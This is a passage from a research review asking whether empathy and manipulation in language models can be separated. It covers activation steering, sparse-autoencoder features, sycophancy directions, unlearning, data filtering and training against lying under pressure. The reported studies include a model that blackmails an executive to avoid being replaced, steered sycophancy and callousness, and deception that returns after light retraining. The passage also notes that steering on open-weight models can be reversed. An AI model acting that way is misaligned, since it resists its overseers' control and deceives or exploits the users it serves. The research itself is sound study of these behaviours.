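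However, this was only a moderate amount of warmth. An instruction to make emotional connection the highest priority raised Llama's empathy score to 4.69, but its scores fell from 74% to 68% on common misconceptions and from 43% to 34% on a test of medical reasoning. Some warmth seems to do no harm if the developer also insists on accuracy, but telling a model to put feelings above everything else predictably makes it worse at other things.

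Users can find a chatbot warm without constant agreement. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports a user study in which participants rated replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They found supportive but balanced replies warmest, and in most situations perceived warmth fell when replies became sycophantic. Conflicts in personal relationships were an exception, with perceived warmth rising again for the most flattering replies. A chatbot that comforts people after quarrels may therefore have to seem a little less warm to remain honest.

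Ibrahim and colleagues likewise conclude that warmth and accuracy may not be independent "by default", but they do not claim that every method of making a model warm would have the same effect. They suggest models could learn the link from human conversation, where people soften unwelcome truths, or from human raters who prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one. Developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train models on examples of people, such as skilled therapists, disagreeing honestly.

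Human ratings may be less to blame than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the signals in human preference data were mixed and largely appropriate. It traced the pressure towards sycophancy during training to the scoring instructions given to the judge. If that is right, much of the problem comes from instructions that developers write and can change.

The link between warmth and sycophancy therefore seems to come from common training data and methods rather than being necessary. This supports the critics of inseparability on disposition, since a developer can make an assistant both kinder and more honest in ordinary use. It supports them less on capability, because a short instruction made Llama much more honest, and a company that profits from agreeable chatbots could just as easily instruct it to be agreeable.

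## Whether empathy and exploitation can be told apart inside a model

Researchers can make a model's answers more or less sycophantic or callous by altering its internal activity while it runs, and some of these changes barely affect its other behaviour. This supports critics of the inseparability argument, who think developers can target the harmful part. But the most direct experiment on exploitation produced a callous model that still described itself as fairly good at reading people, a combination the argument's supporters would expect.

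### Finding a direction and pushing along it

The simplest way to find a behaviour in the numbers that a model's layers produce is the subtraction Cheung and Yang used for warmth and compliance. If *h* is a layer's activity, then

*w* = (average *h* with the behaviour) − (average *h* without it)

The result, *w*, is a direction. To test whether it affects what the model does, researchers add a multiple of it to the layer's activity while the model writes. This is activation steering:

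new *h* = *h* + α*w*

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. Suppose a layer had only two numbers instead of thousands, and they averaged (3, 5) for flattering replies and (2, 1) for plain ones. The direction would be the difference, (1, 4). If the layer's activity is (2, 2), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (2.5, 4), and steering with α = −0.5 changes it to (1.5, 0).

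A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) explains that this tool is needed because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The autoencoder is a separate network that converts a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list. Each entry, or feature, ideally stands for one concept. Each feature also has its own direction, so researchers can use it to steer the model with the same formula, as in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a paper on sycophancy.

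*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) describes separate features in Claude 3 Sonnet for empathy, sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. These labels are interpretations, so the features may not provide the separation the critics want. The empathy feature activates on text such as "I have braces, too" and "I'm an orphan too", so it may have more to do with claiming common ground than with compassion.

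Steering matters because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify a writer's emotion from the activity of a small Llama model. It chose correctly among ten emotions 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that saw only the words. When the model replied, its activity matched the user's emotion less closely than the user's message had, with the largest drop for fury. This may not be a failure of empathy, since a good reply to a furious person is rarely furious. Bollepally and colleagues did not steer the model, so they could not test whether the emotion they detected affected the reply.

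The direction that best detects a behaviour may also not be the best one for changing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared two ways of computing directions in one Llama model. For deception, a trained classifier was better for detection and the difference in averages was better for steering. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can fully explain why steering works. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats steering failures as signs that a behaviour doesn't correspond to a single fixed direction.

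### A callous model that claims to read feelings

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B towards the dark triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements as a remorseless manipulator, and again as a kind and honest person. They then picked three sparse-autoencoder features that were much more active in the manipulator's responses. The features' labels were manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting without consequences.

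The steered model rated its own empathy and answered questions about what it would do in twelve hypothetical situations, such as whether it would report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage. All scores in the table run from 1 to 5, and higher scores for the situations mean darker choices.

| Condition | Callousness | Cognitive empathy | Dark choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.77 | 3.92 | 1.38 |
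| Three features turned up | 3.73 | 3.50 | 2.15 |
| Same features turned down | 2.10 | 4.42 | 1.33 |
| Features chosen by label, turned up | 3.00 | 3.80 | 1.33 |
| Instruction to be Machiavellian, no steering | 5.00 | 4.27 | 4.83 |

Turning up the three features raised callousness by almost two points, while cognitive empathy fell by less than half a point. The model also became more willing to report the colleague's mistake and to claim credit for a team's work; both answers rose from 2 to 4. Berg and Lulla compare this pattern to people with dark traits, who they say understand feelings without sharing them, though studies of people only partly support that description.

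Dark choices changed by 0.77 on a five-point scale, which Berg and Lulla report as an effect size of 10.62. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large, but that benchmark doesn't suit this experiment. An effect size divides the change by the spread of the scores, which in a study of people reflects how much individuals differ. Here it reflects only how much one model's answers varied when the researchers asked the same questions five times, which was less than a tenth of a point. The fall in cognitive empathy has an effect size of around 10 by the same calculation, so if 10.62 is taken as evidence of a huge change in dark choices, the model's empathy can hardly be called intact.

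A more serious weakness is that nobody tested how well the model reads emotions or exploits people. The model was told that it was taking a personality questionnaire and should answer with a single digit. The cognitive empathy score is therefore the model's rating of its own ability to read emotions, or the rating its character would give itself. The dark choices are also only statements about what it would do. A better experiment would give the steered model an emotion test with right answers and then let it try to exploit someone in conversation.

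Berg and Lulla's finding that deception did not change rests on two measures, one of which is weak evidence. In a game where the model advises another player who trusts it, its answers were the same in every condition, even when the researchers instructed it to be deeply Machiavellian. Its answers also stayed the same when they swapped the payoffs of the two options. The model seems to have recommended option B regardless of the payoffs, in which case the game did not test whether it would lie.

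The other measure was two of the twelve situations, about letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Both stayed at the lowest score under steering. Their scores can rise, because the Machiavellian instruction produced an average of 4.83 across all twelve situations, which is possible only if these two averaged at least 4. So steering the three features does seem to leave some kinds of deception unchanged. But it also raised the model's score for letting a useful misunderstanding persist (from 2.00 to 3.60), and in a moral dilemma the steered model endorsed hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both involve deceiving someone by staying silent, so the line between exploitation and deception is less clear than the paper's title suggests.

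Developers would mostly want to turn such features down, but doing so barely reduced dark choices, perhaps because they were already close to the minimum. Callousness rose slightly, and the proportion of dilemmas in which the model endorsed harm for little benefit doubled from 20% to 40%. The features chosen by their labels (threats, narcissistic, and Machiavellian concepts) made the model's self-descriptions more callous without making its choices darker. A developer who turned down a feature because its label sounded sinister might change only those self-descriptions.

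### Separate kinds of agreement

The evidence for separate behaviours is better for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Agreement is sycophantic if the model accepts a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5, even though it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. It is genuine if the user says 6 and the model agrees. Sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant", can accompany either answer.

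The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour using arithmetic problems and simple facts. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, they were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.07. The model apparently represents agreement first and distinguishes the two kinds later, although the user may see the same words in both cases. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

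Steering mostly changed only the intended behaviour. The table gives the change in that behaviour and the larger of the changes in the other two, both in percentage points and averaged across layers.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
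| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

This is good evidence that a developer could reduce false agreement without making a model contradict users who are right, though doing so may leave the flattery in place. The separation was weaker on harder material. On questions about common misconceptions, steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else. In longer conversations of five turns, where users pressed a false assumption, steering made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier.

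The two kinds of agreement differ in these tests only in whether the user's claim is true. The direction that separates them may therefore partly reflect how the model represents truth, rather than anything like a tendency to please the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. They also did not study emotional validation, the kind of sycophancy closest to comfort. A lonely user is more likely to encounter this kind, such as being told that his friends don't deserve him, than agreement with wrong arithmetic.

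### Empathy in several overlapping parts

Empathy is harder to separate into components. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) searched three models with seven or eight billion parameters for three components of a supportive reply: acknowledging the person's emotion, expressing an understanding of their situation, and asking them to say more. For each component, they subtracted the average of 100 replies that lacked it from the average of 100 that had it, then used the difference to steer the models.

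All three directions worked, but they interfered with each other. In Llama, steering towards questions raised the score for questions by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the score for emotional acknowledgment by 0.23. The direction for understanding pointed partly away from the other two in every model, with cosines between −0.25 and −0.53. Some of this may be simply because a short reply that asks a question has less room for sympathy. Even so, a developer who strengthens one part of empathy may weaken another.

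The inseparability argument depends on cognitive empathy, which these studies measure worst. When Ha and colleagues steered Llama strongly towards expressing understanding, its score from an automatic classifier rose by 1.08 points, but its score from another model judging the same replies rose by only 0.07. The unsteered replies had already scored 1.88 out of 2 with that second model, so there was little room for improvement.

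In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) tested whether such instruments can detect the changes that steering might cause. Given 16 pairs of equally warm replies, a similar classifier could not reliably identify which reply in each pair showed a more specific understanding of the person's situation. Steering towards understanding had no measurable effect, but because of the classifier's poor performance, Jisun concluded that the effect was unmeasurable rather than absent.

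Jisun had more success with affective empathy, meaning replies that express an emotional response. Steering raised the score in all three models, but by only 26%, 8% and 4% of the normal difference between replies to emotional and neutral messages. So a direction can be easy to detect but give only weak control. Six volunteers also could not reliably tell which reply in each test pair was warmer.

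Ha and colleagues also told the models to act as particular characters, such as a cynic or a psychotherapist. These short instructions could change empathy scores a great deal, and the cynical role lowered Llama's emotional acknowledgment by 0.55. The three empathy directions accounted for only about 3% of the resulting change in the models' activity, measured by squared size. Three random directions would account for less than 0.1%, so the empathy directions are relevant. Much of the remaining change may concern style rather than empathy, but a developer could not rely on holding the model steady along these three directions to prevent a change of character.

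### Emotions and character traits

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They computed a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's activity over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average for all emotions. They call the resulting patterns of behaviour functional emotions and do not take them as evidence that the model feels anything.

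In dialogues, the model represented the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion along nearly perpendicular directions. This is the closest these studies come to showing a separation between reading a feeling and expressing one. The separation is incomplete, because the representation of the other party's emotion also seemed to include how the speaker might react to it.

Kindness and sycophancy were harder to separate. Steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from it made the model harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings "a profound gift" and advised the user to paint joy and healing instead. Steering away from "loving" made it reject the belief more bluntly than the unsteered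 model did. A developer who used this direction to reduce sycophancy would therefore lose some gentleness too. A narrower direction like Vennemeyer and colleagues' might avoid that loss, but they measured praise rather than gentleness, so the two directions can't yet be compared.

The same study tested exploitation with a scenario in which an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Slight steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and equally slight steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. With strong steering towards "angry", the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage.

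The calm model had read the same emails, including the executive's plea to keep the affair private. Nothing suggests that it had stopped understanding his fear, although the researchers did not test this. If it still understood, steering changed how the model used its knowledge of his weakness without removing that knowledge. People who think empathy and exploitation are separable can then fairly say that steering separated the disposition to exploit him from the understanding of his fear. But steering the model equally far in the opposite direction brought the blackmail back.

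Developers can also steer character traits with persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automatic procedure starts from a plain description of a trait and collects responses that do and do not show it. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity for the two sets of responses. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress a trait that appeared during fine-tuning, or monitor the model's activity for signs of the trait. Monitoring may be safer because it doesn't affect the model's other behaviour, but it would miss any manipulation that did not move the activity in the expected direction.

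### A control that turns both ways

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, used steering to make Llama-3.1-8B more empathetic and better at negotiating. They first looked for the places in the model where changing the activity most affected its choice between a fitting word and an unfitting one. After the news that floods had destroyed entire villages, for example, "That's devastating" fits. They then steered only at those places, which were layers 2 and 3 at the last 15 tokens of the prompt for empathy, and layers 2 and 4 across the whole prompt for negotiation.

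Human raters gave the steered single replies an average of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 for the unsteered model, though each condition had only 10 to 46 replies. Some of the warm replies were badly out of place. In one exchange, a speaker asked who the other person was sledding with. The answer was "My roommates", and the steered model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." In longer conversations, automatic scores for positive tone were far above those of a prompted baseline, but they were equally high without steering, so steering cannot explain the improvement.

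Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that empathy and negotiation depend on different locations. The evidence is weak, because both used layer 2 and the negotiation prompts were a different kind of text. More importantly, they did not check whether steering towards empathy left negotiation unchanged. They warn that the method could serve "manipulation, emotional exploitation, or deceptive rapport-building at scale". Vennemeyer and colleagues also warn that their directions could make models "manipulatively agreeable".

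These warnings follow from how steering works. Adding a direction to a model's activity doesn't teach it anything, so a model that becomes exploitative under steering must already have had the skills it uses. Turning the direction down suppresses the behaviour only while the developer keeps steering. Berg and Lulla's results support the critics on disposition, because callousness changed much more than self-rated empathy. But if such self-ratings reflect real skill, the results also support the inseparability argument on capability, because a callous model that still understands people has the skills to exploit them.

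With the Machiavellian instruction, the model got the maximum score for callousness and a higher score for cognitive empathy than the unsteered model. The instruction was one paragraph of text, and writing it required no knowledge of the model's internal activity. If a developer found and suppressed a direction for exploitation, the proper test would be to give the model this kind of instruction, then check whether it could still manipulate people and whether it could still recognise distress. None of these experiments included both checks.

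Who can control the steering depends on who has the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, customers can change the instructions but not the internal activity, so the company can steer against exploitation and keep that steering in place. With an open-weight model, anyone can leave the steering out or reverse its sign. Finding a direction takes little data, since Ha and colleagues needed only 200 examples for each one. Berg and Lulla found that reversing a direction may not produce the exact opposite effect, but a scammer only needs a model that understands people well enough and is no longer steered away from exploiting them.

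## Whether manipulation can be trained out of a model and stay out

Developers can train a model to lie much less under pressure while keeping it useful, but a little further training brings most of the lying back. This result covers only false statements, which are one of several forms of manipulation. No published study appears to have tried to remove emotional manipulation, or persuasion in general, from a language model, so the evidence comes mostly from work on biology, hacking, toxic language and lying.

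Steering works only while someone applies it, whereas a change to the weights stays with every copy of the model. One way to make such a change is data filtering, which keeps a model from learning a skill by leaving out the text that teaches it. Unlearning tries to remove a skill the model already has. Developers can also leave the skill in place and train the model not to use it.

Filtering and unlearning are attempts to change a model's capability, while restraint is a disposition. For example, a companion app might say it will be sad if its user leaves. Filtering would prevent the model from learning to write such a line, and unlearning would remove the ability afterward. A model trained in restraint could still write the line but wouldn't.

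### Keeping a model from learning

Filtering training data to remove dangerous biology has worked well. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents on biology that could help someone cause harm. A program searched the text for suspicious terms such as "pathogen" and discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. On questions about dangerous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

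O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the effect of filtering would last by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. A model that merely hides a skill can recover it quickly, but the filtered models had learned little of the skill in the first place.

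Filtering may work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering out a subject weakened larger models more on that subject, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. But filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well when given a passage containing the answer.

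The Chinese company Moonshot had less success when it tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

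Moonshot may have made the cuts too late. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the cuts probably did not affect what the base had learned in pretraining. Hacking also overlaps with skills that Moonshot wanted to improve, because finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

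### Why social skill is harder to filter

Emotional skill resembles hacking more than virology in this respect, because its harmful and helpful uses require many of the same abilities. It also appears much more widely in human writing.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering training data has been less successful against toxic text than against biology. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. In other researchers' experiments, models trained on little toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered models, even though both had received safety training. Those researchers speculated that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

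Most manipulation requires no specialist knowledge either. Guilt trips and calculated flattery appear in novels, divorce memoirs and letters to advice columns, often on the same page as the kindness a developer wants the model to learn. A model trained on text filtered strictly enough to remove them all would give poor advice to a woman whose brother makes her feel guilty whenever she won't lend him money.

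It might not even prevent the guilt trip. A model could still learn that people feel guilty when they think they have hurt someone, and that guilty people try to make amends, and then put the two together. A company could also supply the missing idea in its instructions, since a guilt trip can be explained in a sentence, while a laboratory procedure may take a whole paper.

Filtering out fraudsters' scripts might still make a model worse at long romance scams, though probably not at one-line farewells.

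### Removing a skill after training

Unlearning usually starts with two sets of examples: a forget set of what the model should lose, and a retain set of what it should keep. Training then tries to minimise

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retention loss

The forgetting loss is high while the model still shows the behavior in the forget set. The retention loss rises as the model gets worse at the things it should keep, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

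An unlearning method that works for facts may not work for behaviour. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, took a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge and used it on toxic language. That method reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one that targeted toxicity in several of the model's layers reduced it by 6–24%. The direction that best identified toxicity changed a lot from one layer to another, so there was no single place to remove it. Manipulation is at least as varied as toxicity, so it would probably need its own method too.

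*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation and hacking among the dangerous skills worth removing that models can acquire in pretraining, and warns that even specialised unlearning methods have been easy to reverse. But the experiments closest to this question concern personas, the consistent characters that a model can adopt when instructed.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove five of these personas, including sycophantic, apathetic and "evil" ones, from six models. They paired each with a desirable counterpart that answered the same questions, such as a caring and engaged persona for the apathetic one. After the unlearning, they asked for the bad personas again, using new questions and reworded instructions. The steering studies did not include such a test.

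Standard methods mostly failed. One made a rude version of Llama much less likely to repeat its earlier rude answers, but the model gave new ones, and its score for losing the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Two other methods scored about 75, but the resulting models' replies scored about 1 out of 100 for quality. Gibberish isn't rude, so a model can score well for losing the persona even when it is useless. Refusals can mislead in the same way, so *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), a study of unlearning narratives, counts them as failures.

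Li and colleagues' own method trained the model away from the bad persona and towards the matching good reply. It consistently suppressed the bad personas and largely kept the good counterparts, but moderately reduced the model's general ability. This supports critics of the claim that emotional intelligence and manipulation are inseparable, since a model that had lost its sycophantic persona could still be honest and supportive. However, the edited model may still be able to describe the persona it no longer adopts, and that description could contain much of what a manipulator needs to know. The benchmark also didn't measure how well the model reads feelings or how it behaves after retraining.

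Unlearning also requires a developer to know what to remove. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about an invented character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. At first, neither behaviour appeared in the models' answers. After the researchers fine-tuned the models only to explain science in Ducky's style, the models also began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

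Across two models and three such pairs of behaviours, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It remained rare when the researchers trained a different style. Unlearning the hidden behaviour could prevent it from emerging, but only because Hahm and colleagues knew it was there. A company that only wanted a more playful chatbot would have had no reason to check how the chatbot talked about friends.

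### Teaching a model not to lie under pressure

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to remove something like manipulation from a model. Tang and Khanna call a statement deceptive if the model asserts something it doesn't hold to be true. An honest model needs to know the truth as much as a deceptive one does, so they tried to remove the model's tendency to lie under pressure without removing its knowledge.

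Tang and Khanna began by asking a model the same question in two contexts. When asked without pressure which Australian town Japan bombed in February 1942, the model correctly answered Darwin. In the other context, its instructions made pleasing the user its most important objective, and the user suggested Sydney. The model told the user that Sydney was right. Tang and Khanna kept a pair of answers only if the model gave the true answer in one context and asserted the false one in the other. They also used pairs in which the pressure came from a role, such as spokesperson for a drug company accused of misleading doctors.

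The experiments used two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek's R1. On new questions, the pressure made R1 lie in 50.4% of cases and QwQ in 66.6%.

One common approach, suppression, makes the recorded lies less likely. But it doesn't specify what the model should say instead, so the model may give a different evasive answer. After suppression, R1 still lied in 25% of cases. QwQ lied in only 2.5%, but of 25 QwQ replies that an automatic check had flagged, 20 kept the flattery and dropped only the false claim, as in "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" Suppression would be a poor way to deal with a manipulative chatbot if it removed the lies but left the flattery.

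Another approach trains the model to copy, under pressure, the reasoning and answer it gave without pressure. This removed nearly all the lying. But the copied reasoning never mentions the instructions, because there were none when the model produced it. The model therefore learned to behave as if it had no instructions, which Tang and Khanna call context blindness. It often gave away surprises it was supposed to keep secret. QwQ had always obeyed an instruction never to use commas, but after this training it obeyed only 20% of the time. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't reveal the damage, because they don't include such instructions.

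Tang and Khanna's method, PACT, makes two changes. The model still learns to give the honest answer, but first writes in its reasoning that it is under pressure and won't let this affect the answer. In the Darwin example, it would write that it is supposed to please the user and that the user believes the answer is Sydney, then work out the answer regardless of either. The training also includes ordinary instructions about format, roles and secrets, with the original model's responses as examples.

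The table gives results for R1 and then QwQ. Secrets are out of 30, and the other figures are percentages.

| Training | Lies under pressure | Secrets kept | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 / 66.6 | 28 / 27 | 82.4 / 94.2 |
| Suppression | 25.0 / 2.5 | 25 / 18 | 82.6 / 96.6 |
| Copying the neutral answer | 2.5 / 0.7 | 2 / 2 | 54.8 / 74.8 |
| PACT | 2.5 / 1.0 | 25 / 28 | 81.4 / 93.6 |

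Both changes were necessary. With only the reasoning about pressure, the models kept 6 and 9 secrets. With only the ordinary instructions, they kept most secrets but usually stopped mentioning the user in their reasoning, which would make it harder for a developer to monitor them. With both, QwQ was right 73.1% of the time under pressure, almost exactly as often as without pressure. Before the training, pressure had cut its accuracy to 4.9%.

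PACT also made the models less willing to take a user's word. On questions they could not answer alone, they agreed with a user's correct suggestion 25% to 30% of the time, down from about 80%. They also nearly stopped accepting false suggestions on such questions. This may be a good tradeoff for trivia, but it would be a worse one for an assistant that often has to trust a grieving or frightened person's account of events.

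The honesty also transferred only partly to other kinds of pressure. Tang and Khanna tested this with the copying method, which trains towards the same answers as PACT. The copying method almost eliminated lying when users pushed back over several turns, but only about halved it when a role gave the model a reason to misstate facts. A company applies much the same kind of pressure when it gives its chatbot a persona and a sales target.

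### Manipulation without lies

A model that stopped lying entirely could still manipulate people, because much emotional manipulation contains no false statement and so would never enter Tang and Khanna's forget set. A clinic's assistant can frighten a patient into an appointment by describing a real but very rare death. A chatbot can wait until the lonely man says good night before asking whether he has heard from Sam. It can also make a user feel guilty by asking, "After everything we've talked about tonight, you're just going?"

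The companion app's claim in its farewell that it will be sad is a borderline case of lying. It could count as a lie if the same model, when asked neutrally, answers that it has no feelings. If its answer varies, the model has no stable belief for the claim to contradict.

Developers might adapt the method to look for changes in the model's behaviour rather than false statements. They could give a model the same conversation with the lonely man twice, once with an instruction to keep him online and once without. If the model suggests ringing Sam only without the instruction, the company's interest has evidently changed the model's advice. This fits Klenk's account of manipulation. However, someone would have to judge which replies were manipulative, because there would be no answer key.

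The result would depend heavily on which part of the conversation the developers varied. If they compared a lonely man with a contented one and trained the model to answer both alike, they would teach it to ignore loneliness. This emotional form of context blindness would produce the loss of empathy that the inseparability argument predicts. If they varied only the company's instruction, the model could keep responding to the man's loneliness while learning not to exploit it. PACT's results suggest that this is possible, but nobody has tried it on emotional manipulation.

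### How easily the behaviour returns

Tang and Khanna's models had not lost the ability to deceive. A little further training on examples of deception restored most of the behaviour, and sometimes made the models lie more often than they had originally. Such training was far less effective at teaching the original models to lie on questions they had previously answered honestly. Measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that deception returned easily because the edited models still detected the pressure and the earlier training had added a late correction, which further training could cancel.

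Ordinary retraining was much less harmful. When Tang and Khanna trained some of the edited models on honest answers to related questions, the models mostly did not start lying again. This is useful because most companies that adapt a model aren't trying to make it lie.

Developers can try to harden a model by simulating hostile retraining while they remove the behaviour. Hardening protected Tang and Khanna's models against the simulated attack but not against stronger ones. The hardened models also made less use of their context, and their reasoning hardly mentioned the user. Tang and Khanna tested hardening on the copying method, which already had this problem, so a model hardened with PACT might lose less of its attentiveness. For now, developers have to choose between a removal that is easy to reverse and one that makes the assistant less attentive.

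Durability matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with suitable equipment can retrain a copy and the company can't recall it. If the company keeps the weights to itself, even a shallow removal may last. Careful removal by one company also offers limited protection if people can download a similar model without it. Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, while Moonshot had reduced its own model's score to 81%.

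Attackers may find it easier to get data for retraining a model to manipulate than for retraining it on dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues hope that good material on dangerous biology will be hard to obtain, and note that researchers spent more than $200,000 building datasets and tests as a harmless stand-in. Examples of flattery and guilt-tripping are much easier to find. Even if developers could keep knowledge of manipulation out of a model as well as filtering keeps out knowledge of dangerous biology, attackers could probably restore it sooner.

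### A fair test of removal

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring three things on the same model: how well it supports people, how well it manipulates them when told to, and how quickly the manipulation returns after retraining. They would need figures from before and after the manipulation was trained out, and a comparison model given the same amount of unrelated training, since almost any training can make a model a little worse.

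Support should include both recognising feelings and responding well to them. General tests are not enough. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking from a small model in a way that also pushed it towards positive sentiment. The proportion of negative sentences it recognised as negative fell from 82.5% to 43.9%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 54.8%. A model with this fault could pass most standard checks and still miss that a user was unhappy. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice questions often overstate success, so the test should rely mainly on open conversation.

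Manipulation is harder to measure because honest persuasion also changes minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that researchers have to separate the two. One way would be to ask volunteers to make a choice with small stakes, such as whether to give away part of a bonus. The model would then try to change their choice, using only honest reasons with some volunteers and any means with others. Independent judges would also have to read the conversations, because a model can try to manipulate someone and fail.

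Suppose that before the removal, the model changes 35% of choices when it uses only honest reasons and 50% when it can use any means, so dishonest methods add 15 points. After the removal, the figures are 35% and 37%. The model is still as persuasive when it uses honest reasons, and dishonest methods now add only 2 points. If its support scores also have not dropped, the removal has separated helping from manipulating, at least as a disposition.

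Retraining would then test whether the model still has the capability. Fan and colleagues found that methods that withstand retraining on the removed material often don't withstand training on unrelated tasks, so researchers should try both kinds of training. They should also compare the edited model with one that never learned to manipulate, or the closest to it that filtering can produce. If the edited model recovers its 15 points after a few examples and the filtered model needs thousands to make the same gain, the edit had only hidden the skill.

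Supporters of the inseparability argument would expect the edited model either to relearn manipulation quickly or to support people less well. Their argument would be seriously weakened if the edited model relearned manipulation as slowly as the filtered one and still comforted people as well as it did before the edit.

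## Whether limits on use can do what removing the skill cannot

A developer who cannot remove a model's capacity to manipulate can still limit how people use that capacity. The developer can turn away dangerous customers and train the model to refuse harmful requests, and governments can ban some uses. These limits work fairly well against people who openly ask for something terrible, and they barely affect the model's helpful abilities. They work much less well when a request looks harmless, or when the company running the chatbot wants to manipulate its own users.

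### Arguing for true and false causes

Talking people out of conspiracy theories is one of the best-tested helpful uses of AI persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

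A model can use the same ability to spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. By their fact-checks, 91% of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The gap between these two effects could be due to chance. Participants also found the model more collaborative when it argued for the theory, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

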